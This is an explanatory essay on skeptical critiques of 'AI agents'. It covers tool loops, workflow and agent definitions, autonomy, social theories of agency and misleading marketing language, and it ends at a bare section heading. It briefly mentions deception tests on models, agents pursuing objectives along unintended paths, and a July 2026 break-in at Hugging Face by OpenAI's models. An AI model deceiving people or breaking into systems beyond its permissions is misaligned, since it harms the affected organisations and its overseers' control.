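# Is "agentic AI" a marketing term? Skeptical critiques of AI agents and their autonomy

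## What is called an AI agent, and what the skeptics claim

An AI agent is software in which an artificial intelligence model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only writes an answer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) places the start of the marketing wave at the end of 2024. Some sellers present their agents as staff. In *The “AI Agent As Coworker” Narrative Is Nonsense*, written for the research firm Forrester, McPartlin describes bus-shelter posters in San Francisco on which the startup Artisan told employers to "Stop Hiring Humans". Skeptics reply that "agent" and "autonomy" are sales categories. They argue that much of what is sold as an agent is ordinary automation with a language model attached, that it follows steps set by programmers,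 and that customers only imagine its initiative. Defenders point to systems that work through tasks in an order nobody wrote down. Whether the two sides disagree about facts or only about a word depends on which systems they have in mind.

### Tools in a loop

Current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text that takes text as input and produces a continuation piece by piece. On its own, the model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or move money. Engineers get around this with tool calls. A developer writes a few functions in ordinary code, such as one that looks up an order or one that searches the web, and adds each function's name, purpose and required values to the model's input. When a function would help, the model can then output a short block in a fixed format that names the function and fills in the values.

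That block is only a request. The ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, detects the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text so far. Then it runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. The text keeps the earlier steps, so it also serves as the model's short-term memory. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison, who had avoided the word "agent" for years as a buzzword, settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

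Here, a model "chooses" a tool when its output, rather than a programmer's code, determines which function runs next, whether or not the model has a mind.

The harness affects how well an agent works more than its plainness suggests. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), a guide by two engineers at the company that makes the Claude models, describes how its staff built an agent for programming tasks and spent more time on the tools than on the main instructions. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, once the agent had moved to a different folder. The staff changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. The agent would have seemed cleverer to a customer, although the model had not changed.

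The guide also drew the distinction that engineers now cite most often, between workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order of steps, even if a model performs some of them, while in an agent the model directs the process as it goes. Anthropic describes several kinds of workflow, including chains, where each model call works on the output of the last, and routing, where a model sorts incoming requests by type and code sends each type down its own path. It recommends the simplest design that works and says that for many applications a single model call, with some retrieved documents and examples, is enough. This advice counts against the view that the category exists purely to sell things, since Anthropic sells the models.

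The boundary between workflows and agents is less clear than the definitions suggest. In one pattern that Anthropic classifies as a workflow, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that no programmer listed and hands them to other models, which sounds a lot like an agent. Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, prefer a scale with five levels. At the lowest level, the model has no effect on the program's course. At the second, its output determines which branch the program takes. At the third, it determines which function runs and with what inputs, and at the fourth, whether the program continues and what it does next. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

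### One refund, three designs

Suppose a customer writes to a shop: "The lamp came in pieces and I'd like my money back."

The shop might run a rule-based script. The customer picks "refund" from a menu and types in an order number. The script checks whether the order is under thirty days old and cost less than fifty dollars. If so, it issues the refund; otherwise, it queues the request for staff. A programmer wrote every condition and reply in advance.

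A workflow with model calls would accept the email as written. One model call classifies it as a refund request, and another extracts the order number and the reason. Ordinary code then applies the same thirty-day rule, and a last model call writes a polite reply. The model's outputs vary with the email, but the steps always run in the same order. Even if the courier's records would show that the parcel went to the wrong address, the workflow has no step for checking them.

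In a tool loop, the developer gives the model a written refund policy and tools to look up an order, read the courier's tracking record, issue a refund, message the customer, or pass the case to staff. When the model looks up the order, the harness returns two lamps, bought a week apart. The model might then check the tracking records or message the customer to find out which lamp broke, and nobody has decided beforehand which it will do.

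| What someone or something has to settle | Rule-based script | Workflow with model calls | Tool loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose (handle refunds) | The shop, before launch | The shop, before launch | The shop, before launch |
| Which actions are possible | Programmer, before launch | Programmer, before launch | Programmer, before launch |
| What the message is about | Customer, from a fixed menu | Model, during the run, from fixed categories | Model, during the run |
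| Which step comes next | Programmer, before launch | Programmer, before launch | Model, during the run, after each result |
| Whether the customer qualifies | Programmer's rule | Programmer's rule, on facts the model extracted | Model, from the written policy, within any limit in the refund tool |
| When to stop | Programmer, before launch | Programmer, before launch | Model, during the run, or the programmer's cap |

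All three can sit behind the same chat window, and a shop could advertise any of them as its "refund agent". Anthropic's guide mentions refunds twice, once as an example of routing in a workflow and once among the actions of a customer-support agent. The extra freedom also costs money. The educational site Understanding Data ran one refund email through a four-step workflow and through a loop, and the loop cost about four times as much. The test covered only a single email, but it suggests why a shop might reasonably build the workflow and still market it as an "agent".

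Even in a genuine loop, the model may have very little to decide. If the developer's written policy is to look up the order, then check the date, then pay or refuse, that policy is a script in English. The architecture allows the model to depart from the script, but only records of actual runs can show how often it does.

### The same argument in the 1990s

The dispute over the term began long before language models. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the research field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) cited a consultancy's forecast that agent technology would be worth about 3.5 billion dollars by 2000. They also worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and to prevent this they distinguished a weak sense of the word from a strong one. In the weak sense, an agent is a system, usually software, that works without direct human intervention, exchanges messages with other agents or people,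 responds promptly to changes around it, and takes some initiative toward goals. The strong sense adds that its builders describe or construct it using concepts normally applied to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation.

The strong sense invites an obvious objection, and Wooldridge and Jennings met it with an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can describe a light switch, quite coherently, as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that someone wants current. The description fits everything the switch does. It is also useless, because anyone who understands the switch has a simpler account. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that talk of beliefs and wants is worth having where a system is so complex that a mechanical explanation stops being practical. This makes agency depend partly on how much the observer knows, which is already close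 to what sociologists say about today's products. (Shoham has kept at it. In a 2025 newspaper article Shoham, by then co-chief executive of the AI company AI21, warned that "agent" would lose its meaning before the technology matured.)

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions of an agent and suspected that each, like their own, grew out of the examples its author had in mind. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits to be started again. A thermostat does qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accepted in order to have a definition at all.

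Under that 1996 proposal, an agent's "own agenda" may consist of goals that a designer put there. Flexibility, explained as actions that "are not scripted", is only an optional property. A program could therefore follow a script from beginning to end and still be an autonomous agent. A vendor who draws on this tradition can call almost any feedback system an agent without lying, so a skeptic who finds a script inside has not shown that the label is false.

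Definitions have multiplied since. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares several. The software company LangChain requires that a language model decide an application's control flow, while the news site VentureBeat requires only that software can reason and perform business tasks using generative AI. Bent would require an agent, at a minimum, to have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue a goal over several planned steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. Willison had gathered 211 definitions from readers before he decided that engineers, at least, had converged on the loop, though others had not. A few weeks after he wrote that, OpenAI told journalists that an agent is a system that can work independently on a user's behalf, and Willison added this to his collection as another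 vague definition.

### Three senses of autonomy

"Independently" is where much of the remaining trouble sits, because it can mean at least three things.

Operational autonomy, the most modest kind, means carrying out a task without a person directing or approving each step. Wooldridge and Jennings had roughly this in mind. The rule-based refund script is fully autonomous in this sense because it pays refunds without an employee reviewing them. A sophisticated tool loop that waits for a clerk to approve every refund is less autonomous than the script. Operational autonomy therefore depends as much on how a firm deploys a system as on the system itself, and it is a poor measure of how clever the system is.

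Open-ended behavior, by contrast, means choosing steps or intermediate goals that nobody assigned or wrote in advance. The script shows none, while the loop shows a little when it checks the tracking record because the order record looked odd. It would show a great deal if, unasked, it started comparing the complaint with last month's complaints to look for a faulty batch. Mitchell and colleagues, who criticize full autonomy, accept that many current agents do more than perform predefined actions, and this is a large part of why they worry.

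Autonomy of ends means setting one's own final goals. Researchers disagreed about this in the 1990s as well. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) recounts that the roboticist Tim Smithers held that autonomous behavior has to originate in the self, and complained that loose usage had blurred the line between autonomous systems and merely self-regulating ones. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook trained a generation of AI students, thought it did not much matter who had set the goal. Willison in effect sides with Smithers about the word, writing that people form their own goals and answer for them, while AI agents do neither.

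None of the refund designs has autonomy of ends, the ability to choose its own goals, and the shop would not want one that did. Skeptics who say that agents are not really autonomous because people give them their goals may well be right, but that does not refute a vendor who promises only that refunds will go out overnight. The vendor makes a similar mistake by showing that refunds go out overnight and inviting the audience to infer that the agent has judgment or initiative.

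### Four claims and the evidence for each

The skeptical case contains at least four claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that many products sold as agents are falsely labelled, because they are not agents even by a modest standard. The industry calls this agent washing. The evidence comes from inspections of products, market surveys and fraud cases, and all of it depends on first fixing the standard. For example, if the model's classification decides which path the program takes, the refund workflow is an agent under LangChain's definition but not under Anthropic's. Some supporters of the claim also overlook that calling the label false for one product implies there is something it would correctly describe.

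Skeptics who claim a scripted mechanism go further, arguing that even products correctly labelled as agents follow steps people wrote. Counting mislabelled products cannot establish this, because the correctly labelled ones might behave quite differently. The relevant evidence includes records of runs, tests on tasks the developers did not prepare for, experiments that change the harness while keeping the model (or the reverse), and reports of agents doing things nobody requested. One well-documented counterexample would refute the claim that agents are always scripted, but a hundred might not refute the claim that they are mostly scripted in ordinary commercial use. Training adjusts a model's tendencies without listing the steps of any future run, so a skeptic who defends the claim by calling training a kind of script is changing the meaning of "scripted".

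Projected agency is the claim that observers supply the agency they report. In the psychological version, people see more initiative in these systems than the systems have, which experiments on users can test. Timaite and Castelle defend a more radical version, in which agency is a status that people grant one another in social life, tied to who has to answer for what, and was never a property inside any human or machine. If they are right, no test of a model's abilities could show that it has agency, and it makes no sense to say that a newer model has more. Their version is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about false labels, at least where that complaint assumes that real agency is something some products have and others lack. The psychological version has a different limit: showing that people over-read a system does not show what the system does, because people can project a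 personality onto a script as well as onto a loop that really is improvising.

The last claim is that the label shifts blame from the firms that build and deploy a system onto the system itself. In a 1995 interview quoted in Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, the agent researcher Pattie Maes already expected people to ask who is responsible when an agent buys something its user did not want. Timaite and Castelle argue that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that models are agents, because accountability may then shift toward an opaque network. Showing that this happens would take evidence of what firms plead in court and write into contracts, whom people blame in experiments, and how managers supervise the work. There is already some evidence on supervision. MIT Technology Review's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) reports that researchers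 at Boston University found that "AI employees" are "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates".

A company can blame its software for a mistake whether the software follows a script or chooses its own steps, but the excuse is more convincing in the second case. If a programmer wrote every step of the refund script, an investigator can trace a wrong payment to the faulty line and the firm that approved it. A shop can much more plausibly deny responsibility when its tool loop paid out for reasons nobody anticipated. Evidence of open-ended behavior would therefore count against the claim that agents are scripted, while giving critics more reason to worry about blame.

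## Social theory: the argument that agency is granted by observers

The worry about blame is part of a larger argument about what agency is. Timaite and Castelle, two researchers at the University of Warwick, argue for a radical version of projected agency. They observe that AI researchers treat agency as something an individual system has, whereas sociologists and anthropologists who study social interaction find that it is a status people grant. They conclude that the common talk of "increasing agency" in models is confused, and that the confusion benefits the companies that sell the models.

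One can accept part of this argument without the rest. Its claim about how AI researchers use the word is fairly easy to check against their texts. But most of the argument depends on the claim that agency is only a status observers grant, which is much harder to check.

### Where AI researchers put agency

Timaite and Castelle searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "language agent", read the most cited works, followed their citations in both directions, and picked six definitions from the mid-1990s as typical cases. Six hand-picked definitions cannot show how common a view was, but the view also appears in recent papers. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes agency as an "intrinsic capacity" and borrows the word "agenticness" from an OpenAI white paper to place systems on a spectrum. Alan Chan and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on the harms of such systems,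 avoid defining agency directly but still describe it as increasing.

Some writers in the 1990s did treat agency as something observers ascribe. In his introduction to a 1997 book on software agents, Jeffrey Bradshaw described an "ascriptive" view on which one person's intelligent agent might be another person's dumb one. Wooldridge and Jennings came close to this view with their light switch example. But Bradshaw also reported that many researchers were more comfortable defining agents by a list of attributes, and Timaite and Castelle seem right that this approach prevailed.

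### A standing that people grant

Timaite and Castelle base their claim about what agency is mainly on other people's research. The linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn wrote in 2001 that it is not useful to talk of having more or less agency, because agency is not a measurable quantity. She argued that researchers should look at how particular societies deal with it. Some of the evidence comes from grammar. English uses the same words, "the boy", whether the boy threw a rock or fell over, but in languages with ergative marking, the boy who throws something takes a different form from the boy who falls. In Samoan, this marking sometimes shows whom the speaker sees as the agent.

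In *Human–machine autonomies*, Suchman and Weber (2016) reach a similar position from the debate about weapons that identify targets and open fire without a person deliberating over the decision. They treat autonomy as an effect of how people talk about machines and divide work between machines and humans, not as an intrinsic capacity of anything, which means that people can also divide the work differently. This matters because international humanitarian law requires humans to answer for acts of killing. If autonomy were a property of a weapon, like its weight or range, more autonomous weapons would look like the next stage of progress, and responsibility would seem to pass to them.

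The most explicit theory comes from Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*. They define agency as a "socially granted license to issue actions", which an entity acquires in social life and which others continue to monitor. Anicker and colleagues distinguish agents from non-agents by the abilities that people attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks. A sociologist can then stop asking what agency really is and study when people start treating an AI system as an agent. (Two of the three also ran an experiment with ChatGPT, in which some participants saw an agent and others did not.)

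This evidence shows that people in different places attribute agency differently, but they could still be right or wrong about whether something has it. Languages also divide up the colors differently, though light has a wavelength whatever a speaker calls it. Two people are married, by contrast, because their community treats them as a couple, and examining either person would not reveal it. Timaite and Castelle's argument requires agency to be like marriage, but the evidence from Ahearn and from Samoan would look much the same if agency were like color.

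Social theorists disagree about whether observers grant agency. Krause argues in *Agency* that an agent must show individual initiative and have some effect on the world, and that this effect depends on how other people respond to that initiative. She explicitly rejects the idea that agency exists only in social practices. *Extended Creativity* (2025) draws on the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, who treat agency as a matter of degree and as spread across networks of people and machines. They do so to avoid choosing between reserving agency for humans and attributing it to everything. A reader who accepts that agency is social could therefore still talk about degrees of it.

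### Flexibility and accountability

To compare the six definitions, Timaite and Castelle use a grid. They take most of it from *Distributed Agency* (2017), a book edited by N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. In this scheme agency has two sides. Flexibility is roughly what someone or something can do, and accountability is how others judge it and respond. Each side has three elements, and at the shop's refund desk they would look something like this:

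| Element | What it means | Rule-based script | Tool loop | Human clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Determining whether a visible action happens | Yes, by a fixed rule | Yes, within its tools | Yes |
| Composition | Designing one's behavior to accomplish something | No, the programmer did that | Partly: the model orders the steps | Yes |
| Anticipation | Foreseeing how others will react | No | Perhaps; a test could find out | Yes |
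| Evaluation | Receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons on demand | No | Customers can ask it for reasons, but complaints go to the shop | Yes |
| Entitlement | A recognized right to act and to give reasons | The right is the shop's | The right is the shop's, within any limit in the refund tool | Yes, through the job |
| Obligation | A recognized duty to act and to give reasons | The duty is the shop's | The duty is the shop's | Yes, through the job |

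The grid also sorts definitions by whether they locate agency in an individual or in a combination of people and things. Someone walking, someone driving and someone behind the wheel of a self-driving car all travel, but the capacities involved belong to a different combination in each case, as does responsibility for an accident.

Timaite and Castelle apply the grid only to definitions, not to systems. They find control and composition in all six of the 1990s definitions. Five of the six also treat the agent as a self-contained individual and include no element of accountability. Wooldridge and Jennings list "social ability" among the marks of an agent, but by this they mean exchanging messages, not answering for one's actions. The exception is the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, who thought autonomy was inherently social. His agents anticipate one another's behavior and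 may owe one another a favor in return for help, so Timaite and Castelle credit his definition with anticipation and obligation. They find evaluation and entitlement in none of the six.

That finding about the literature helps explain why engineers had so little to offer when people began asking who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Timaite and Castelle also conclude that the 1990s notion of agency was incoherent if one takes accountability to be fundamental to agency. The grid cannot establish that accountability is fundamental. An engineer from 1995 could answer that the field left out accountability on purpose, because it wanted a word for software that copes with a changing environment and had no theory of responsibility to offer.

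Flexibility also poses a problem for the claim that "increasing agency" is nonsense, because it consists of capacities, and the refund designs differ in them. When an order contains two lamps, the loop can put together a new sequence of steps and the script cannot. A tester could measure whether the loop does this well. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, presents this capacity as the whole point of such systems: people set the end goal and the constraints, and the system works out the means, much as a passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination without specifying every turn. A researcher who claims that models have increasing agency could say "flexibility" instead and keep most of her meaning.

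Timaite and Castelle could answer that the flexibility may not belong to the model. When Anthropic's engineers fixed their coding agent by changing how a tool accepted file paths, the system as a whole became more capable, though the model stayed the same. This is a good reason to be careful about what one is measuring, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

They cite Kockelman's view that current language models fall short on flexibility too. He argues that a model has access to the words around a word but hardly any to the things those words refer to. According to a footnote, Kockelman was discussing models without outside software. A refund loop receives the courier's record mid-run and can act on it, so his objection needs more work before it applies to the products now sold as agents.

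### The same theory applied to people

If observers grant all agency, they grant human agency too, and some philosophers accept this. *A Social Status Conception of Agency* (2000), a Georgetown University dissertation, treats human agency as a socially conferred status and concludes that oppression harms people's agency itself. The usual theories assume that oppressed people remain agents and are harmed as agents. The dissertation's view is not absurd, and it captures part of what it is like to live among people who refuse to treat you as answerable for anything.

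But the theory can't be used to show that AI agents are scripted tools, because under it the clerk and the refund loop both have exactly as much agency as others grant them. If people grant agency to the clerk but not to the loop, that is a fact about people. One still has to examine the run to find out whether the loop followed steps that somebody wrote in advance.

Other skeptics argue from how the systems work, and their arguments are hard to combine with this one. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems lack agency because people set their purposes from outside and because the systems behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers deliberately built in. Jaeger (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, denies that artificial "agents" are proper agents or ever will be. Both positions assume that some fact about a system makes it an agent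 or not, which Timaite and Castelle reject. The argument from determinism also proves less than it seems to, because a fully deterministic chess program can still play a sequence of moves that no programmer wrote down or foresaw.

Timaite and Castelle discuss safety researchers who test whether models deceive people, sometimes with prompts that tell the model it wants to achieve a certain goal. They argue that researchers who use such a prompt are treating the model as an agent before the experiment has begun, which is a sensible warning about experimental design. On their theory, language models are therefore agents, but only for these researchers. Oddly, this means that two people can look at the same run, disagree about whether an agent produced it, and both be right.

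*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) raises this problem for a related status, that of a being to whom others owe moral care. If society confers that status simply by perceiving it, then interface design or enough advertising can create it. The same would seem to hold for agency, in which case a vendor could make its product an agent by advertising it heavily enough.

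Anicker and colleagues offer the start of a reply. They write that not every entity can grant agency, and that a license that others monitor is more than a first impression. Timaite and Castelle likewise expect AI agency to make practical sense only once people consistently hold the systems accountable, or the law does. They point out that California has granted self-driving cars something like a license, for a limited domain and with insurance attached, and has revoked one. This deals with the posters, but it brings capacities back in. Only the state can confer a driving license, but an examiner watches the candidate drive first. A regulator licensing AI agents will also want to know what they can do, and a theory that treats agency as nothing but the license does not help her test this.

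Suchman (2016) seems to recognize this when the question is practical. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing to a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva, she defined autonomy as self-directed action by humans, machines or systems that combine them, and held that such action is lawful only with awareness of the situation. Whether a weapon and its operators can tell a soldier from a civilian does not depend on whether anyone grants them agency.

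### Prediction and degrees

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" gives the observer a role without giving up on facts about the system. An observer takes the stance by treating a thing as if it had beliefs and wants and working out what it would sensibly do. The attribution is warranted when it predicts what the thing does. Suppose the refund loop has found two lamps on the order. Someone who supposes that it "wants" to know which lamp broke will predict that it checks the courier's record or writes to the customer, and may well be right. For the rule-based script the supposition adds nothing, since anyone can read the thirty-day rule. The stance therefore helps predict the behavior of one design and not the other, even though an observer adopts it in both cases.

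Critics answer that a stance can be useful without being true. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that people attribute mental properties to things because doing so is useful, and regards this as harmless with a thermostat. But he argues that language models produce output good enough to sustain the attribution long after it has stopped being a mere convenience, and people start to mistake it for a description of what the system is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more cautiously that people's habit of seeing intentions in AI cannot count as evidence that AI has them, since people readily see intentions even in very simple stimuli. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, add that common sense is not equipped to detect agents among products designed to fool people.

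These replies are effective against anyone who relies on an impression, but less so against someone who writes down a prediction before the run and checks it afterwards. A shop would have to do that anyway before letting the loop pay refunds.

Fenoglio has a deeper objection. For him, the agency that matters is a position in a practice where others can challenge what you do, sanction you and hold you to your commitments. He intends that no behavioral evidence could show that a system occupies such a position, which makes his thesis immune to progress in AI. But on his thesis, a three-line script also has no less agency than the most capable system ever built, since neither has any standing. When he describes agentic systems as "advances in workflow automation", he is making an engineering claim that the argument about standing does not support. He even allows that such a system may behave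 in open-ended ways, pursuing its objective along paths its designers neither intended nor anticipated, though he calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". He denies that the system sets its own ends or becomes accountable for what it does.

Symons and Abumusab would rather drop the single threshold between agents and non-agents. They think philosophers tend to measure everything against a normal human adult, while technologists dismiss the difference. Their minimal account does not presume that an agent has intentions or mental representations of its own, and it allows several dimensions of agency, each a matter of degree. One of their examples is a Google assistant that could attend video meetings on a user's behalf, deliver talking points and take notes. The assistant has little or no inner life, but if everyone sent one, the meeting would not survive as an institution. They argue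 that judging such effects in advance requires understanding what kinds of agency a system has.

Timaite and Castelle welcome the attention to context but object that this account still treats agency as something an individual entity "has". That describes the account correctly, but it is hard to see why it is a defect unless one already accepts that agency is only a standing granted by observers. The objection does reveal a limit of the minimal account. A list of what the meeting assistant can do will not settle whether a promise it makes in the meeting binds the person who sent it.

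### Who benefits from the word

On that sort of question the relational theory is at its best, because responsibility really is something that people assign. The sociologist Monica Casper warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans can deflect attention from the people who hold the power. She was partly answering theorists such as Bruno Latour, for whom anything that makes a difference is an actor, down to a door closer. Timaite and Castelle extend the warning to AI companies. They are particularly worried about proposals for legal personhood, which they think could lead to "agency washing", meaning that corporations escape liability for what their AI agents do. (Despite the similar name, this is a different complaint from agent washing. There the product is less of an agent than the label claims, while here the firm benefits if everybody takes the label seriously.)

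A firm would benefit if victims could sue only its AI agent, because the agent owns nothing and they would collect nothing. The law already has tools for this problem, such as vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit at work. Timaite and Castelle agree with legal scholars who think AI agents are unlikely to gain full personhood in the near future.

Fenoglio goes further and argues that accountability "does not migrate" to a system at all, a view he applies to the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. But this fits poorly with the rest of his theory. If human practices confer standing, they could presumably confer some on a machine, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might. A safer claim is that accountability has not migrated so far. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*,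 Fourie (2026) describes how a machine might be given some standing. He separates legal agency from moral agency, so a legislature could recognize an AI system as a legal agent without considering it a moral one. He thinks this option becomes more relevant as systems pursue intermediate goals of their own and their actions become harder to trace to particular people. A skeptic about agency might see this as the loophole Timaite and Castelle fear.

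So far this establishes a motive, but it does not show that the public goes along. Timaite and Castelle cite research suggesting that when a robot's action hurts someone, people tend to look for another human to hold to account. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) studies the question experimentally, varying an AI system's agency and autonomy and measuring what people see as the cause of an outcome. The design treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which Timaite and Castelle would dispute, but it can still test their claim about blame.

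### Critics who accept that the systems work

Timaite and Castelle's thesis about standing should hold even if the products keep improving, since it never depended on what models can do. Some of their supporting arguments could weaken, because they rest on limitations that engineers are working to fix. They ask users whether they would praise or blame an agent, and suggest that doing so would be pointless because present models do not go on learning from experience. They also ask whether an agent can answer for its actions, and note that a model's explanations of its earlier outputs are unreliable. Their last question, whether you would give an AI agent a gift and expect one back, is the best of the three because it is hard to imagine technical improvements changing the answer.

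They also predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, thinks critics should stop relying on such forecasts. His title plays on "stochastic parrots", the name that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave language models in 2021 for reproducing likely patterns from their training data. Salvaggio argues that agentic systems combine many such parrots into a flock. He thinks the description still holds, but he grants that the new products are better and can rewrite code until it works, and that memes about their mistakes do not reflect most users' experience.

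He asks who benefits from AI's usefulness, who bears the burden, and which decisions move from public debate to automated systems that companies and governments control. He resists the temptation to end every criticism with "and it doesn't even work!" because a system that did not work would threaten nobody's job, and if the industry were about to collapse, its critics would only have to wait.

Salvaggio therefore disagrees with skeptics who insist that the products are merely tools or merely hype, although he shares most of their politics. His list of harms is mixed in the same way as Timaite and Castelle's questions. In one example, a household budget program has a value fixed in its code that works for the single man who made it but causes overdraft fees for a single mother. Better models might catch that error. In another, an automated system wrongly denies a retiree benefits. Better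 models might make such cases rarer, but she would still need an official with the authority to reverse the decision and the duty to explain it.

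## Analysis of language: how one word carries two meanings

A company can correctly call its software an "agent" in one sense of the word while misleading customers who understand it in another. Linguists call a word polysemous when it has several related senses. For example, "newspaper" can mean a printed paper or the company that publishes it, and this rarely confuses anyone. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines when such flexibility becomes harmful.

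They call polysemy innocent when a speaker relies on context to make the meaning clear. It becomes strategic when the speaker benefits from keeping two senses in play, either because different audiences hear different things or because the speaker can later deny one of them. Strategic polysemy can be harmless, as in puns. They worry about a variety they call glosslighting, a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Someone who glosslights uses a familiar word that has a narrow technical definition, benefits from the associations of the everyday sense, and falls back on the definition if anyone objects.

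Political insinuation works in a similar way. When George W. Bush named the 1857 Dred Scott case as a bad Supreme Court decision, he explicitly criticized only a ruling about slavery, but opponents of abortion could hear a hint that he was willing to overturn *Roe v. Wade*.

LaCroix and colleagues do not think glosslighting requires an intent to deceive. An engineer can sincerely mean the narrow sense of a word and still glosslight if outsiders will predictably hear the broad one. They compare her to people who pick up a loaded phrase such as "inner city" without knowing its history. They still hold her responsible because she could have foreseen the misreading, and they don't think scare quotes or a footnote excuse her.

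This makes the charge easier to prove, but also milder. Their descriptions of strategic polysemy also differ on intent. One requires the speaker to intend both senses, while others include speakers who intend only one. Under the looser descriptions, an engineer whose conference paper ends up in a newspaper is glosslighting, and so is a salesman who wants hospital managers to imagine a tireless employee. We can then no longer use the term to distinguish which of them behaved badly.

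### From the definition to the headlines

According to LaCroix and colleagues, an agent in the everyday and philosophical sense acts autonomously toward goals, can deliberate and form intentions, and sometimes bears moral responsibility. In the technical sense, an agent is a program that maps inputs to outputs, possibly in a loop or with a reward signal, and need not have intentions or awareness.

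Google's product definition mixes the two meanings of "agent". It describes AI agents as software that can "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users", and says they have reasoning, planning, memory and some autonomy to make decisions. In May 2025, within days of Google's announcements about agents at its I/O conference, TechCrunch wrote that "Google's AI agents will bring you the web now" and WIRED asked "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" If somebody objects that software has no goals, Google can retreat to saying that "agent" is a technical term for a model that calls tools in a loop.

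The sequence is less clear than it looks. LaCroix and colleagues cite a version of Google's page dated December 2025, which cannot have prompted headlines from May, although the conference announcements may have. The WIRED headline is also a question about responsibility, the same one that the word supposedly hides.

A bigger gap is that they assert the retreat without documenting it. They quote no company that promised autonomy and then, when challenged, claimed to have meant only a loop. They have better evidence for another term, "chain of thought", which refers to text that a model writes before its final answer. The 2022 paper that made the term popular leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, but its title states that the method "Elicits Reasoning", so the bold and cautious senses appear in the same document. Comparable evidence for "agent" would be an advertisement that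 promises autonomy and a later statement to a customer or a court that the company meant only a loop.

In everyday use, "agent" can also mean a representative, such as an estate agent, a sense that LaCroix and colleagues don't discuss. Google's phrase "on behalf of users" fits this sense well. Bent reports that a nonprofit group has proposed the word "agentiality" for how far a user has authorized a system to represent them. A customer who understands "agent" this way will expect loyalty more than initiative, and a shop's refund agent may not show her that loyalty, however cleverly it works.

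LaCroix and colleagues concede that "agent" has a legitimate technical history in robotics, decision theory and reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. They object that the word's meaning shifts between audiences. Glosslighting therefore differs from false labelling, because a product can meet one of the 1990s definitions and still mislead a buyer who has never heard of them. A complaint about such a product would have to rest on what buyers think the word means. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites user studies that link perceiving AI as humanlike to inflated expectations.

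### "Simply a loop"

LaCroix and colleagues also make a claim about how the technology works, writing that an agentic system is "simply a loop" of model outputs and tool calls. They attribute the appearance of initiative to repeated model calls inside well-established architectures, and say people can mistake the randomness of a model's output for spontaneity.

This describes the harness accurately but leaves out whatever selects the next step. A computer's processor is also simply a loop that fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches another, whether it is running the rule-based refund script or a chess program that beats its author. We therefore can't tell from the loop alone whether somebody wrote the steps in advance.

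Suppose the shop's programmer writes the refund loop in twenty lines of code that don't mention lamps or couriers. During a run, the order turns out to include two lamps, and the model generates a request for the courier's record. That step depends on the trained model and on text that arrived during the run. A simple loop can therefore produce behavior that its programmer did not write, although under a strict enough written policy the same loop may only follow a script.

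The point about randomness is stronger. If the loop checks the courier's record on one run in ten regardless of what the order contains, the check is random, and a customer who credits the system with initiative is mistaken. A tester could find out by running the case many times with one lamp on the order and many times with two. If the checks become much more common with two lamps, the system is responding to the ambiguity.

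The claim that machines only follow orders is older than electronic computers. In a letter of 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender quotes the letter as an early warning against hype. Lovelace's remark fits the refund script well, but it fits the loop less well because of the word "know". The shop's programmer used a trained model because she doesn't know how to write a rule for every complaint a customer might send.

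### Old research under a new name

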